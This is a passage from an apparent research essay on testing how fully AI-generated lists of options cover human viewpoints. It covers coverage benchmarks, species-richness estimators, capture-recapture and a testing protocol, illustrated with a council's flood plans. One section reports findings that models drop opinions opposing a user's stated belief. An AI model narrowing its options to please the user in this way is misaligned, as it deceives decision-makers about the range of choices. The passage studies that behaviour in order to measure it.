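The gun control question shows how strict this standard is. Only OpenAI's o4-mini covered any of the six groups, with the scores of 0.33 and 0.66 from the earlier example. The other seven models scored zero. An even-handed summary could mention all six views and still score zero if every group felt only partly represented. A list of options either includes "ban assault weapons" or omits it, so OvertonBench may understate how many positions a model would offer as separate items.

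The rankings also depended on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest and DeepSeek V3 lowest, but on the everyday questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. A council therefore can't pick a model by its overall score and assume it will do well on flood plans. Political neutrality isn't a good substitute for a coverage test either. It correlated negatively with coverage (−0.41), though the correlation was weaker (−0.32) when calculated from the models' ranks alone.

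### From single answers to lists

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the OvertonBench score always improves when an answer includes more views. Adding one group's view may lower another group's approval of the answer, and longer answers are harder to read. The first problem is milder in a list of options, because a councillor who wants buy-outs can ignore the flood wall. The second remains, because a list of thirty plans takes a long time to read.

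Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing lists in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 1,039 essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a former *New York Times* feature in which several invited writers answered the same question. They gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. In one condition, each model had to write as many essays in one response as there had been human writers, and vary the central claims as widely as possible. Each response was in effect an option set of about five. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments were substantially the same.

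A typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments, from 50 percent for Claude to 55 percent for Gemini. The five models together covered 74 percent, including 98 percent of the arguments that several writers had made but only 68 percent of those that a single writer had made.

Models did far worse when they weren't asked for variety. Kim and colleagues also had each model write separate essays and picked one representative argument per model. Only 3.4 percent of these arguments were unique among the models, compared with 65.3 percent of human arguments in samples of similar size. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar case. When asked for variety, four of the five models argued for better education about hand washing,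 as one writer had. Only one model made another writer's point that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

A list can also look balanced and still leave out much of the debate. On questions with two clear sides, asking the models for variety brought the share of supportive essays to 49.6 percent, compared with 49.7 percent for humans. But each model missed about half of the human arguments in the debates as a whole. A council that checked only whether its list had equal numbers of plans for and against a flood wall could easily overlook such a gap.

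Variety within a list doesn't guarantee coverage either. In Gemini's sets, 82 percent of the arguments were unique, well above the human figure, but many matched nothing the writers had said. Across the five models, 40 to 52 percent of the arguments had no human counterpart. That is low validity by the usual formula, but the reference set had only about five essays per debate, so some of the unmatched arguments may be good ones that no invited writer made.

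The feature ended in 2018, so the models may have seen the original debates in training. To check whether this explained the results, Kim and colleagues looked separately at six forums that the magazine *Boston Review* published between May 2025 and February 2026. Models that were asked for variety covered 54 percent of the human arguments there, about the same as before. All six forums appeared after Gemini's training data ended, but only one or two appeared after GPT's and Claude's. The other two developers don't disclose when their training data ends.

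### How much a second group of people would cover

Neither OvertonBench nor *Argument Collapse* includes the sixth step, so it isn't clear how far the models fell short of people. The newspaper debates provide a rough estimate. In samples of up to five writers, about 35 percent of the human arguments matched another writer's. If a second panel of five resembled the first as much as the first panel's members resembled each other, it would match about 40 percent of the first panel's arguments. The models' 50 to 55 percent would then be higher than the human figure. The 40 percent figure may be too low, because editors may have chosen writers who disagreed, and a second panel chosen in the same way could overlap with the first more than the members of one panel overlap with each other. Even so, covering half of the arguments with five essays may be a respectable result.

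Yang and colleagues made this comparison, counting a human answer as covered if a model's answer fell within a set radius of it. The radius was the median distance from a human answer to the fifteenth-nearest other human answer. They averaged the results over 50 random splits of the human data into a reference set and a second sample of the same size.

| Task | Models | Second human sample | Models relative to people |
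|---|---|---|---|
| List uses for a rope | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Name ten unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Write Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The human baseline of 0.89 is high partly because half of the human answers have at least fifteen others within the radius, so a second sample of the same size will almost certainly include an answer near each of them. A sample of only four or five human answers would cover much less. A fair baseline for a short list of options therefore has to come from an equally short list of human answers.

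The size of the gap also depends on the radius. With a smaller radius, the models covered 21 percent as much as people did on the rope task, and with a larger one they covered 60 percent as much. They covered less than people at every radius Yang and colleagues tried. Pooling several models' output helped less with each model added, and the pool still covered less than a single human sample.

The models fell furthest behind people on unusual answers. In the fan fiction task, for example, the human passages that one model covered were 30 percentage points more likely to feature the books' own characters than the passages it missed, which more often had characters from outside the series. Part of this difference may arise because the models wrote complete stories on request, while the human texts were excerpts from stories that fans had published for each other.

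These results come from five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The larger ones had no consistent advantage, but the range is too narrow to predict how a leading model would do. The newspaper debates are better evidence about leading models, because the models tested there were much stronger and still missed many one-off arguments. The rope task is still relevant to option sets in one way, because its prompt asked for lists of distinct, feasible uses.

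### How finely to divide positions

A test can give almost any coverage score, depending on how broadly or narrowly it defines the positions. In OvertonBench, the number of groups per question ranged from 3 to 19. One question, about gay conversion therapy, had 13 groups among about 60 people. Three models covered two of these groups, scoring 0.15 when the groups were weighted equally and 0.82 when they were weighted by size. These figures imply that each of the other 11 groups had a single member.

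A one-person group may represent a real minority view, like that of the only tenant in the sample who wants to move, or just someone who voted a little erratically. With about 60 respondents, there is no good way to tell. Members of a group approved of each other's statements 85 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for statements from outside the group. The groups clearly reflect some real differences in opinion, though some neighbouring groups probably differ only in detail. This is another reason to require a minimum level of support, and a council could publish the score both with and without the smaller groups.

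Broad positions raise coverage scores. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reports 85 percent coverage of medical values, more than twice the typical OvertonBench score, but mentioning patient autonomy in an answer is much easier than satisfying the people who hold a particular view on gun control.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured coverage at two levels in the same texts. They clustered sentences from human reviews of 100 books by topic. They then sorted each book's reviews into five types, which they call perspectives, based on the mix of topics in each review. Five models wrote reviews of the same books, sometimes in the role of various fictional people.

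With these roles, a Gemini 2.5 model covered 98 percent of the topics but only 34 percent of the perspectives. Across all models and prompts, coverage of perspectives ranged from 28 to 52 percent, while held-back human reviews covered 98 percent. So the models could mention nearly everything that readers talk about and still combine it in only one or two ways. Similarly, an AI could address cost, fairness and wildlife in every flood plan it lists and still propose a higher wall for the city each time.

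The gap between the two levels may be smaller than it looks. The researchers seem to have described each review by the number of sentences on each topic, rather than by each topic's share of the review. A long review and a short one with the same mix of topics could then count as different perspectives, which would favour people if their reviews vary more in length. The highest coverage of perspectives also came from the smallest model at a high temperature, so some of the measured coverage may come from erratic writing.

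These studies divide opinions so differently that their scores aren't comparable. A comparison of two models, or two prompts, should use the same reference set for both. Peter and colleagues add that such tests usually report how much is missing without discussing which topics are missing or what follows from their absence. For the council, the inclusion rate of buy-outs is more useful than any average.

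### When the model knows what the user thinks

A council rarely asks a neutral question. It may say that it is leaning towards higher defences when it asks for options. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduces PluralEval, a test that can measure the effect of such remarks. Its reference sets come from WildSCOPE, a collection of about 1,200 Reddit discussions. The discussions cover economics, politics and personal conflicts in which somebody asks whether they were in the wrong. The researchers grouped the opinions in the comments, then had a language model judge which of these opinions a set of answers expressed.

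Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, and the models mainly left out opinions that opposed it. Including a belief also made GPT-4.1 worse at judging which opinions other people favored. In a follow-up check on the personal conflicts, it correctly identified which of two opinions had more votes on Reddit 77.4 percent of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent of the time after a prompt that included a belief.

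*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that an average over many users can hide this problem. Suppose half of all councils lean towards walls and get three kinds of wall, while the other half lean towards moving people and get three kinds of relocation. The lists together cover both approaches, but each council sees only one. A tester should therefore calculate coverage for each list separately and use prompts with the kinds of hints real users give.

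A peer reviewer made a related objection to PluralEval, which counts an opinion as covered if it appears in any of several answers to the same prompt, even though most users see only one answer. Pooling answers is appropriate if the council will ask several times and combine the results. Otherwise, it overstates how well the council's list covers people's opinions.

### Who supplies the positions

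The participants in OvertonBench were English-speaking Americans who take paid surveys online. The discussions in WildSCOPE come from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male, and *Argument Collapse* relies on people whom editors invited to write. Each source leaves out people whose views a council might need. The survey by Wu and Bodhwani, which covers work up to October 2026, found only four coverage studies that met its criteria, none of which compared countries or social groups.

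A small sample can easily miss the people a decision affects most. If 3 percent of the city's residents live in the flooded district, a random sample of 60 has a 16 percent chance of including none of them. On average it would include about two, which is too few to show how opinion in the district is divided. The council should survey the district separately and report coverage for both the district and the city, because a list might include four-fifths of the positions held across the city but only half of those held in the district.

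AI can also influence the reference set. The first OvertonBench participants had no earlier answers to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. For the political questions, they used statements that people had written in a pilot study. For the other 45 questions, a GPT model wrote eight statements per question, imitating the style and values of people from the pilot. Participants added their own statements as the study went on, so the effect is probably limited. But votes can separate two groups only if the groups disagree about at least one statement. If the AI-written statements never mentioned a view, early votes couldn't reveal who held it. A council can avoid this by collecting a first round of statements from residents before voting starts.

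### Automated judges

Matching options to positions by hand takes time, so most of these tests use a language model as the judge. Its reliability depends on the task. In *Argument Collapse*, the judge and two human annotators decided whether the arguments in each of 100 pairs overlapped substantially. The judge agreed with each annotator on 93 percent of the pairs, and the annotators agreed with each other on 90 percent. The judge did considerably worse when it had to choose among four degrees of similarity.

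For PluralEval, the judge and the human raters agreed on 80 percent of 100 pairs. In most of the disagreements, the judge accepted an answer that was on the right topic but expressed a subtly different opinion. This leniency inflates scores. If a list covers 40 percent of the positions and the judge wrongly credits it with a fifth of the rest, it scores 52 percent. The researchers argue that comparisons between models still hold because the leniency applies to all of them, but vague options benefit most, which may distort those comparisons. A lenient judge might count "explore relocation support" as a buy-out, while a more specific plan for temporary housing would get no such credit.

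Yang and colleagues' neighbourhoods use a measure of distance instead of a judge, but the measure has similar problems. They had two people and two language models check 600 pairs of nearby texts. For the rope task, the checkers found a clear match in 77 percent of the pairs that counted as covered and 23 percent of those that didn't. Pairs of human answers matched 83 percent of the time. For fan fiction, only 32 percent of the covered pairs clearly described similar events. Distance therefore works fairly well for short ideas but much less well for longer texts, and a flood plan of several pages is more like the longer texts.

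OvertonBench gives its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harder task of predicting how well a particular person will feel represented. The judge's input includes the person's own written answer and some of their ratings of other models' answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on a five-point scale. Averaging the person's ratings of the other seven answers gives an error of 0.70, so the judge was only slightly more accurate.

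Poole-Dayan and colleagues nevertheless report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores for the models and the human scores. They calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time. The other seven models kept their human ratings in every comparison, so high agreement is likely even if the judge is mediocre. If all eight models are ranked by the judge's scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement concerns Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge may be good enough to discard weak candidates early in development, one use Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but not to decide between models with similar scores.

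A judge may also share the generator's blind spots if both models learned from similar text. It may fail to recognise a position that the generator rarely produces, or confuse it with a more familiar one. Wu and Bodhwani therefore advise checking judges against people, especially on perspectives that the judge is unlikely to handle well. The council could ask a few tenants who want to move whether the options that the judge matched to their position would give them what they want. Random spot checks are less likely to catch these errors, because few of the sampled pairs will involve a rare position.

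### Newer models

The eight models that people rated for OvertonBench came out in 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used the automated judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 got 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. The judge overrated Claude by 0.10, so the differences among the top three are too small to be meaningful. Gemini 3 Pro's low score suggests that the judge, also a Gemini model, did not favour its own family. These scores are no evidence that coverage improves as models become more capable. *Argument Collapse* tested even newer models, but its test has not been run on earlier ones, so it can't show a trend either.

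Poole-Dayan and colleagues have published their data, including all 28,992 ratings, so developers can run new models on the same 60 questions at little cost. A council with its own question, such as one about a flood plan, would first have to collect ratings from residents, because the judge needs ratings from people who have read other answers to the same question.

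## Testing for omissions without a complete list of positions

A survey rarely finds every position that people hold. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* reviews research in which 12 to 16 interviews were enough to find a study's main themes, and explains that small samples reveal only the most common ones. If the survey and the generator both miss a position, the generator's coverage score doesn't fall.

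A tester can still learn something about the missing positions from how often the known ones come up.

### The chance of something new

Suppose the council's staff ask the model for a single flood plan 100 times, each time in a new conversation. They sort the answers into 12 positions, a finer division than the five used so far. Three of the positions appear only once and two appear twice. With $n$ for the number of options and $f_1$ for the number of positions that appear once, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next option expresses a new position is

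$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{3}{100} = 3\%$$

This works because we can compare the position of each of the 100 options with those of the other 99. Three options have a position that appears in none of the others, so the next option should have a new position about 3 times in 100. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War. According to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016), Turing never published it but let Good do so.

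The estimate has almost no systematic error, but it varies a good deal by chance. As the number of options $n$ grows, its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ but its typical error only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many options (Lee and Böhme, 2024, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*). Here, a different hundred answers might easily have had one or six positions that appeared only once, giving an estimate of 1 or 6 percent.

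The number of positions still missing is harder to estimate. The *Chao1 estimate* also uses $f_2$, the number of positions that appear twice:

$$\hat{N} = N_{\text{seen}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 12 + \frac{3^2}{2 \times 2} = 14.25$$

Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give a short derivation. Suppose the number of times each position appears follows a Poisson distribution with the same mean, $\lambda$. Then $f_1/f_0$ should be about $\lambda$ and $f_2/f_1$ about $\lambda/2$, where $f_0$ is the unknown number of positions that never appeared. Combining the two gives $f_0 \approx f_1^2/(2f_2)$, or 2.25 in the example. Real positions aren't equally common, and the rarer ones are more likely to be missing, so 14 is best read as "at least about 14".

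Both formulas need independent draws. Options within a single list aren't independent, so a tester studying lists should count lists instead of options. Suppose 25 lists of four options contain 12 positions, and three of these appear in only one list each. Setting aside each list in turn shows that another list should add about 3/25, or 0.12, new positions, so roughly one further list in eight would contain a new position.

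In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) grouped language models' answers by meaning and applied such estimates to detect wrong answers. They mostly used ten answers per question. In a simple model where a few meanings dominate, ten answers will probably miss at least one meaning if there are more than four. They also found that the usual estimate of entropy, which is used to calculate the effective number of ideas, was too low on average at such sample sizes. A tester who calculates an effective number from ten answers will therefore tend to underestimate the generator's range.

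Sorting mistakes have a large effect because the estimates depend heavily on positions that appear only once. If the staff misread one of the many flood-wall plans as a new position, $f_1$ rises to 4, the number of observed positions rises to 13 and the Chao1 estimate rises from 14 to 17. Chiu and Chao discuss the same problem in DNA studies of microbes, where reading errors create species that don't exist and species seen once can make up more than 60 percent of the total. They ignore the observed $f_1$ and estimate it from the species seen two, three and four times. A council's sample is too small for that, but its staff can reread the three plans whose positions appear only once.

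### How far ahead the estimates can reach

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would trap in another two years. Good and Toulmin later found a simple formula for estimating this: the number of species trapped once, minus the number trapped twice, plus the number trapped three times, and so on. For Corbet's data, the estimate is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

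This formula quickly becomes erratic beyond a doubling of the sample. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) proved in *Estimating the number of unseen species* that smoother versions can predict accurately for a future sample up to about $\log n$ times the size of the original, where $n$ is the original sample size, and that no method can do better for every possible distribution. Because the logarithm grows slowly, even huge samples support only modest extrapolation.

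*Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues, 2013) shows what goes wrong beyond that point, using a sample of 26,079 soil bacteria from 2,880 species. The study constructed three imaginary communities, with 10,000, 100,000 and a million species, that would all produce practically the same sample. In each, the rare species together made up only 0.5 percent of the organisms, so the number of rare species hardly affected the sample. The council's 3 percent could likewise consist of two positions or two hundred.

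Chao's method can get even the ranking of two communities wrong. In another example constructed by Haegeman and colleagues, it estimated that one community had almost ten times as many species as a second, when the first really had a twentieth as many. They recommend comparing communities by measures that give rare species less weight, such as the effective number. These measures are useful to a tester who wants to know which of two generators is more varied, but less so for studying coverage bias, where the rare positions are often the ones that matter.

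### What the generator never produces

All of these methods estimate what the generator would eventually write if someone kept asking in the same way. A position with zero probability, such as one that a sampling cut-off blocks completely, does not affect the counts. A very narrow generator can therefore appear nearly complete. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) describes a language model that wrote 4,000 research ideas per topic, only about 200 of which were not near-duplicates of earlier ones. By the end, new batches contained few new ideas. A Good-Turing estimate would correctly have shown that the model would produce little else, but researchers in the field surely had ideas that weren't among the 200.

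In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) estimated how many distinct product ideas for college students GPT-4 could produce. They state that they can estimate only the number of ideas a particular technique can find, not the number in the whole space. Their estimate was about 3,700 with a basic prompt and 4,700 with one that had the model draft short ideas and then make them bolder and more different, although the space of possible products was the same for both. In their long runs, the model could see its earlier ideas, which would have helped it avoid repeats and may have made both estimates too high.

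Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, looked for ideas that a model misses by measuring the distance from each of 200 student ideas to the closest idea in a growing pool from GPT-4o. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell less, from 0.762 to 0.711. Some human ideas may therefore lie in regions that the model seldom reaches, however many ideas it writes.

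### Combining two incomplete lists

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two lists to estimate what both have missed. Ecologists use it to count animals, and public health researchers to count cases of disease or deaths that several registers record incompletely. Suppose the model produces 12 positions, a panel of residents and engineers produces 15, and 9 appear on both lists. The model has found 9 of the panel's 15 positions, or 60 percent. If it finds 60 percent of all positions, its 12 must come from a total of 20:

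$$\hat{N} = \frac{N_{\text{model}} \times N_{\text{panel}}}{N_{\text{both}}} = \frac{12 \times 15}{9} = 20$$

The two lists together contain 18 of the estimated 20 positions, so about two are missing from both. Chapman's formula, a variant for small samples, gives a total of 19.8. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses this formula to count cross-references in a computer-checked proof.

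*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for the method: the sources must be independent, the matching between them must be accurate, every case must have the same chance of appearing in a source, and the population must not change between sources. The last is easy to meet if both lists answer the same question about the same plan. The other three often fail for positions, and the same counts of 12, 15 and 9 can arise in very different situations.

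| Situation | Positions that exist | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds 60 percent of positions and the panel 75 percent, independently | 20 | 20 |
| Ten positions are well known and each source finds 90 percent of them; of 20 obscure ones the model finds 15 percent and the panel 30 percent | 30 | 20 |
| The panel has found everything, and three of the model's options aren't real positions | 15 | 20 |

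The middle row shows the effect of shared blind spots. The well-known positions appear on both lists and create a large overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. If there were another 50 positions that neither source could think of, the estimate would still be 20. Researchers who count deaths have the same problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that the estimate is too low when cases in one register are more likely than other cases to be in a second. For example, when the police and labour inspectors know that a death happened at work, the doctor who certifies it probably knows too.

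A language model and a panel have many such connections. Both draw on the same newspapers and planning reports, and some panel members may ask a chatbot for ideas. The tester should at least prevent panel members from using chatbots. Panel members also shouldn't see the model's list, because if they try to add what is missing from it, the overlap will be artificially small and the estimate too high.

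Errors in matching can also raise the estimate. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, notes that children counted twice but not recognised as the same child would inflate its totals. If the council's staff overlook one match, the overlap falls from 9 to 8 and the estimate rises from 20 to 22.5. Invalid options also raise the estimate, as the last row of the table shows. When one list is complete, the estimate equals the true number divided by the validity of the other list, in this case 15 divided by 0.75.

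A third list can reveal some of these connections. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because detecting dependence between two requires another one. Suppose the council separately asks a tenants' association, which names ten positions, and the model and the panel each have eight of them. If the model and the panel were independent, they would share about 6.4 of the ten on average, and would share all eight only once in 45 tries. If they do share all eight, they probably tend to miss the same positions, and the true total is probably above 20.

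With several lists, researchers can also fit models that allow pairs of lists to be dependent. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) explains that these models still assume no interaction among all the lists at once. A position that nobody in the city has discussed would violate this assumption. The council should therefore treat 20 as a rough minimum, provided its staff have checked the matches and removed invalid options.

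### Estimates of what models leave unsaid

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version of the Good-Toulmin formula to estimate how much models know beyond what appears in their answers. With their method, KnowSum, they asked a model the same question many times, discarded invalid answers, grouped the rest by meaning, counted how often each item appeared, and estimated how many more items would appear in 100 times as many answers. For mathematical theorems, they asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and checked the names against reference works.

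They conclude that models typically express only 20 to 50 percent of their estimated knowledge. The individual results vary more than that.

| Task and model | Items seen | Estimated total | Share expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 |
| Theorems, GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 |
| Human diseases, Llama 3 70B | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Human diseases, Qwen2.5 7B | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
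| Uses for language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 696 | 3,013 | 0.23 |

The first two rows show why such estimates can be useful. GPT-3.5 named more theorems, but more of GPT-4o's were rare, so GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Open-ended questions like the one in the last row are the most relevant to a council. On two such questions, most models had expressed about 23 percent of what Li and colleagues estimated they could produce.

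That number may be unreliable. Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting it. This worked well for samples up to three times larger than the visible part, but the published totals extrapolate to 100 times the sample, far beyond what this test covers or Orlitsky and colleagues' theorem guarantees. The formula also produces fairly similar shares from very different situations. If every item appeared exactly once, it would give a share of 10 to 15 percent, depending on one setting, whether thousands or millions of items remained unseen. The near-uniform 23 percent may therefore result as much from the method as from the models.

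The estimates also rose when the researchers used a clearer prompt or a higher temperature, or turned off nucleus sampling. So "what a model knows" here means what it would output under particular settings if someone prompted it a hundred times as often, which no council will do. Still, KnowSum suggests that the generator may be able to produce a large part of what a list omits.

### Comparing kinds of position

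To look for coverage bias, a tester has to compare how often the AI omits different kinds of position that are alike in merit, feasibility and support. An estimate that eight positions are missing isn't enough, because those positions may have nothing in common.

Suppose testers collect 60 planning questions from different towns. For each one, they choose a technical measure and a measure that gives residents a say, such as a vote. The two have about the same support among people, and planners consider both feasible. The generator then writes one list per question. The technical measure appears on 30 of the 60 lists and the participatory one on 12, so the inclusion rates are 50 and 20 percent. The 95 percent interval for the gap is

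$$0.50 - 0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{60} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{60}} = 0.30 \pm 0.16$$

or roughly 14 to 46 percentage points. A gap of zero is well outside this range, but the data can't distinguish a moderate bias from a very large one. Narrowing the interval by half would take 240 questions.

The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, although each question produces a result for both measures. A more precise analysis uses only the questions where the list included one measure but not the other. Suppose 8 lists include both measures, 22 include only the technical one and 4 include only the participatory one. If the generator were equally likely to include either measure, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur about once in 1,900 tries.

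Generating many lists for each question gives a better estimate of that question's inclusion rates, but it can't replace testing more questions. Three thousand lists about a single flood would show only how the model treats that flood. Testers should calculate the rates for each question first and then compare them across questions.

The matching on support depends on the accuracy of the survey. If 12 of 60 respondents favour a vote, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. When participatory measures are generally less popular than technical ones, the survey will on average have overstated support for those that appear to match, so part of the gap will reflect real differences in support. A second survey of the chosen pairs would show whether the match holds.

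A position that never appears in a sample of lists may still have a small inclusion rate, $r$. The chance that $n$ independent lists all omit it is $(1-r)^n$, and setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on $r$ of about $3/n$. If 100 lists all omit a residents' vote, for example, its inclusion rate is below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 300 lists. At a rate of 1 percent, if a million people ask for such lists, about 10,000 of them will still see a residents' vote.

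### Finding out why a position is missing

Changing one feature of the prompt can show whether that feature affects which options appear. Suppose the council's usual prompt mentions that the request comes from the engineering department. The tester generates 200 lists, removing this remark from the prompt for a random half of them. If a vote appears on 15 of the 100 lists generated with the remark and 35 of the 100 generated without it, removing the remark raised the rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32. The council can then leave the remark out of its prompt.

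Any change to a prompt may alter the answers a little, so the tester also needs to try a change that shouldn't matter, for comparison. For example, Terwiesch and colleagues scored sets of product ideas from GPT-4o by how different the ideas were from one another. The plain prompt scored 0.679. Adding randomly generated personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised the score to 0.757, but adding random Shakespeare sonnets raised it only to 0.686. Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the personas rather than simply from adding text.

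A different experiment tests whether a model is unable to propose a missing position or just doesn't propose it by default. The tester asks for the position directly, for example "Write a plan for a residents' vote on the flood defences". Planners then judge the result alongside plans for other measures, without knowing which model or prompt produced each one. A good plan shows that the model leaves the position out by default. If the model refuses or writes a weak plan, changing how the council asks for a list probably won't be enough to fix the omission.

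Research on factual questions suggests that default behaviour often explains omissions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that the strongest models it tested store more than 95 percent of the facts in its benchmark, and finds that failures to recall them are the main source of error. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied three small open-weight models and drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. They trained a simple classifier to score answers using the models' internal activity. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. Repeated sampling would have suggested that the model hadn't stored these answers.

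A direct request, however, already contains the idea, so a model that writes a good plan for a vote may only be following instructions well. Smaller hints are more informative. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer to questions the models had got wrong. On English questions whose answers were longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Random tokens made the models less accurate, and plausible but wrong tokens did the same in a check on one family of models, so the improvement depended on the token being correct.

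The hint helped most when the model had nearly chosen correctly. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third of those in which the right token had ranked below the thousandth. A tester of flood plans could use a similar series of hints, asking first for any plan, then for plans that involve residents in the decision, and finally for a vote. If votes first appear at the second stage, the model can suggest them with only a slight hint. The rates from these studies won't apply directly to flood plans, which don't have one right answer as factual questions do.

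An apparent omission may also arise because the judge fails to recognise a position that is in the list. To check this, researchers can write lists containing known positions of both kinds being compared, some in unusual wording, and mix them with the generator's lists before the judge sees them. Suppose the judge recognises every planted technical measure but only half of the planted participatory ones, and rarely credits a list with a position it doesn't contain. If the observed inclusion rates are 50 percent for technical measures and 20 percent for participatory ones, the true participatory rate is about 40 percent, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10. If the judge finds all of 30 planted positions of one kind, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of about 10 percent on its miss rate for that kind.

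### Searching through many comparisons

A tester who compares enough kinds of position will find a gap somewhere, even without real bias. With 20 independent comparisons and no bias, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 percent threshold is 64 percent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 must fall below 0.25 percent. The gap between technical and participatory measures in the example passes, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 0.05 percent of the time. It wouldn't pass if the testers had sorted the positions into 20 kinds and compared every pair, since that makes 190 comparisons and lowers the threshold to 0.026 percent.

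The limit for absent positions also needs a correction. If a tester wants 95 percent confidence in the limits for 20 absent positions at once, each limit rises from $3/n$ to about $6/n$.

Choosing the categories after reading the lists is harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many other categories the tester might have chosen. If ten positions all have a true inclusion rate of 50 percent, the five that happen to appear most often in ten lists will lead the other five by more than 20 percentage points on average. A creative reader can usually find something that the leading five have in common. The pattern may still be real, and the tester can check by writing down the categories and then testing them on new questions.

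### A protocol

The following procedure adds these checks to the test against a reference set. Another team could run it on any kind of question that it can recruit people to answer.

1. Collect 120 questions of the kind that the overseer will really ask and split them at random into 60 for exploration and 60 for the final test.
2. Have a panel and at least one separate group, such as engineers or tenants, answer every question without access to any AI output.
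3. Group the answers into positions and survey a new sample of people to measure support for each.
4. Generate 25 lists for each exploration question, each in a new conversation, with the prompt, model version and settings that the overseer will use.
5. Mix in lists with planted positions of every kind under study. Have the judge match all the lists, and reread by hand every position that appears on only one list.
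6. For each question, report the expected number of new positions in another list and a lower estimate of the total. Add the capture-recapture estimate, and use the third source to check for shared blind spots.
7. Use the exploration questions to choose one main comparison between two kinds of position. Write down the categories, the matched pairs for the 60 final questions, and the analysis, and give the document to someone outside the team before generating any lists for the final questions.
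8. Generate lists for the final questions in the same way. Compare the average inclusion rates of the two kinds across questions, with a 95 percent interval. Correct the threshold for any further comparisons, and correct the rates if the judge missed planted positions of one kind more often.
9. For the positions with the lowest inclusion rates, change one feature of the prompt at a time, alongside a change that shouldn't matter. Then give increasingly specific hints, ending with a direct request.
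10. Publish the prompts, lists, matches and all comparisons, including those that showed no gap. Repeat steps 4 to 9 with fresh final questions when the model or the prompt changes.

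## What training learns from choices among narrow sets

A position that a generator leaves out of a list of options will also be missing from the record of what people chose. Developers train reward models and later generators on such records, so the omission can affect people who never saw the original list.

### Inferring values from choices

To work out what people want from what they pick, a learner needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The standard one is that people usually pick the better option, and that mistakes are more likely when the options are close in value. In the form used by Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, the probability that someone picks option $c$ from the option set $S$ is

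$$P(c \mid S) = \frac{e^{\beta v(c)}}{\sum_{x \in S} e^{\beta v(x)}}$$

Here $v$ is an option's value to the person, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and when $\beta$ is very high they always pick the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula becomes $\sigma$ of the difference in value, the same expression used to train reward models.

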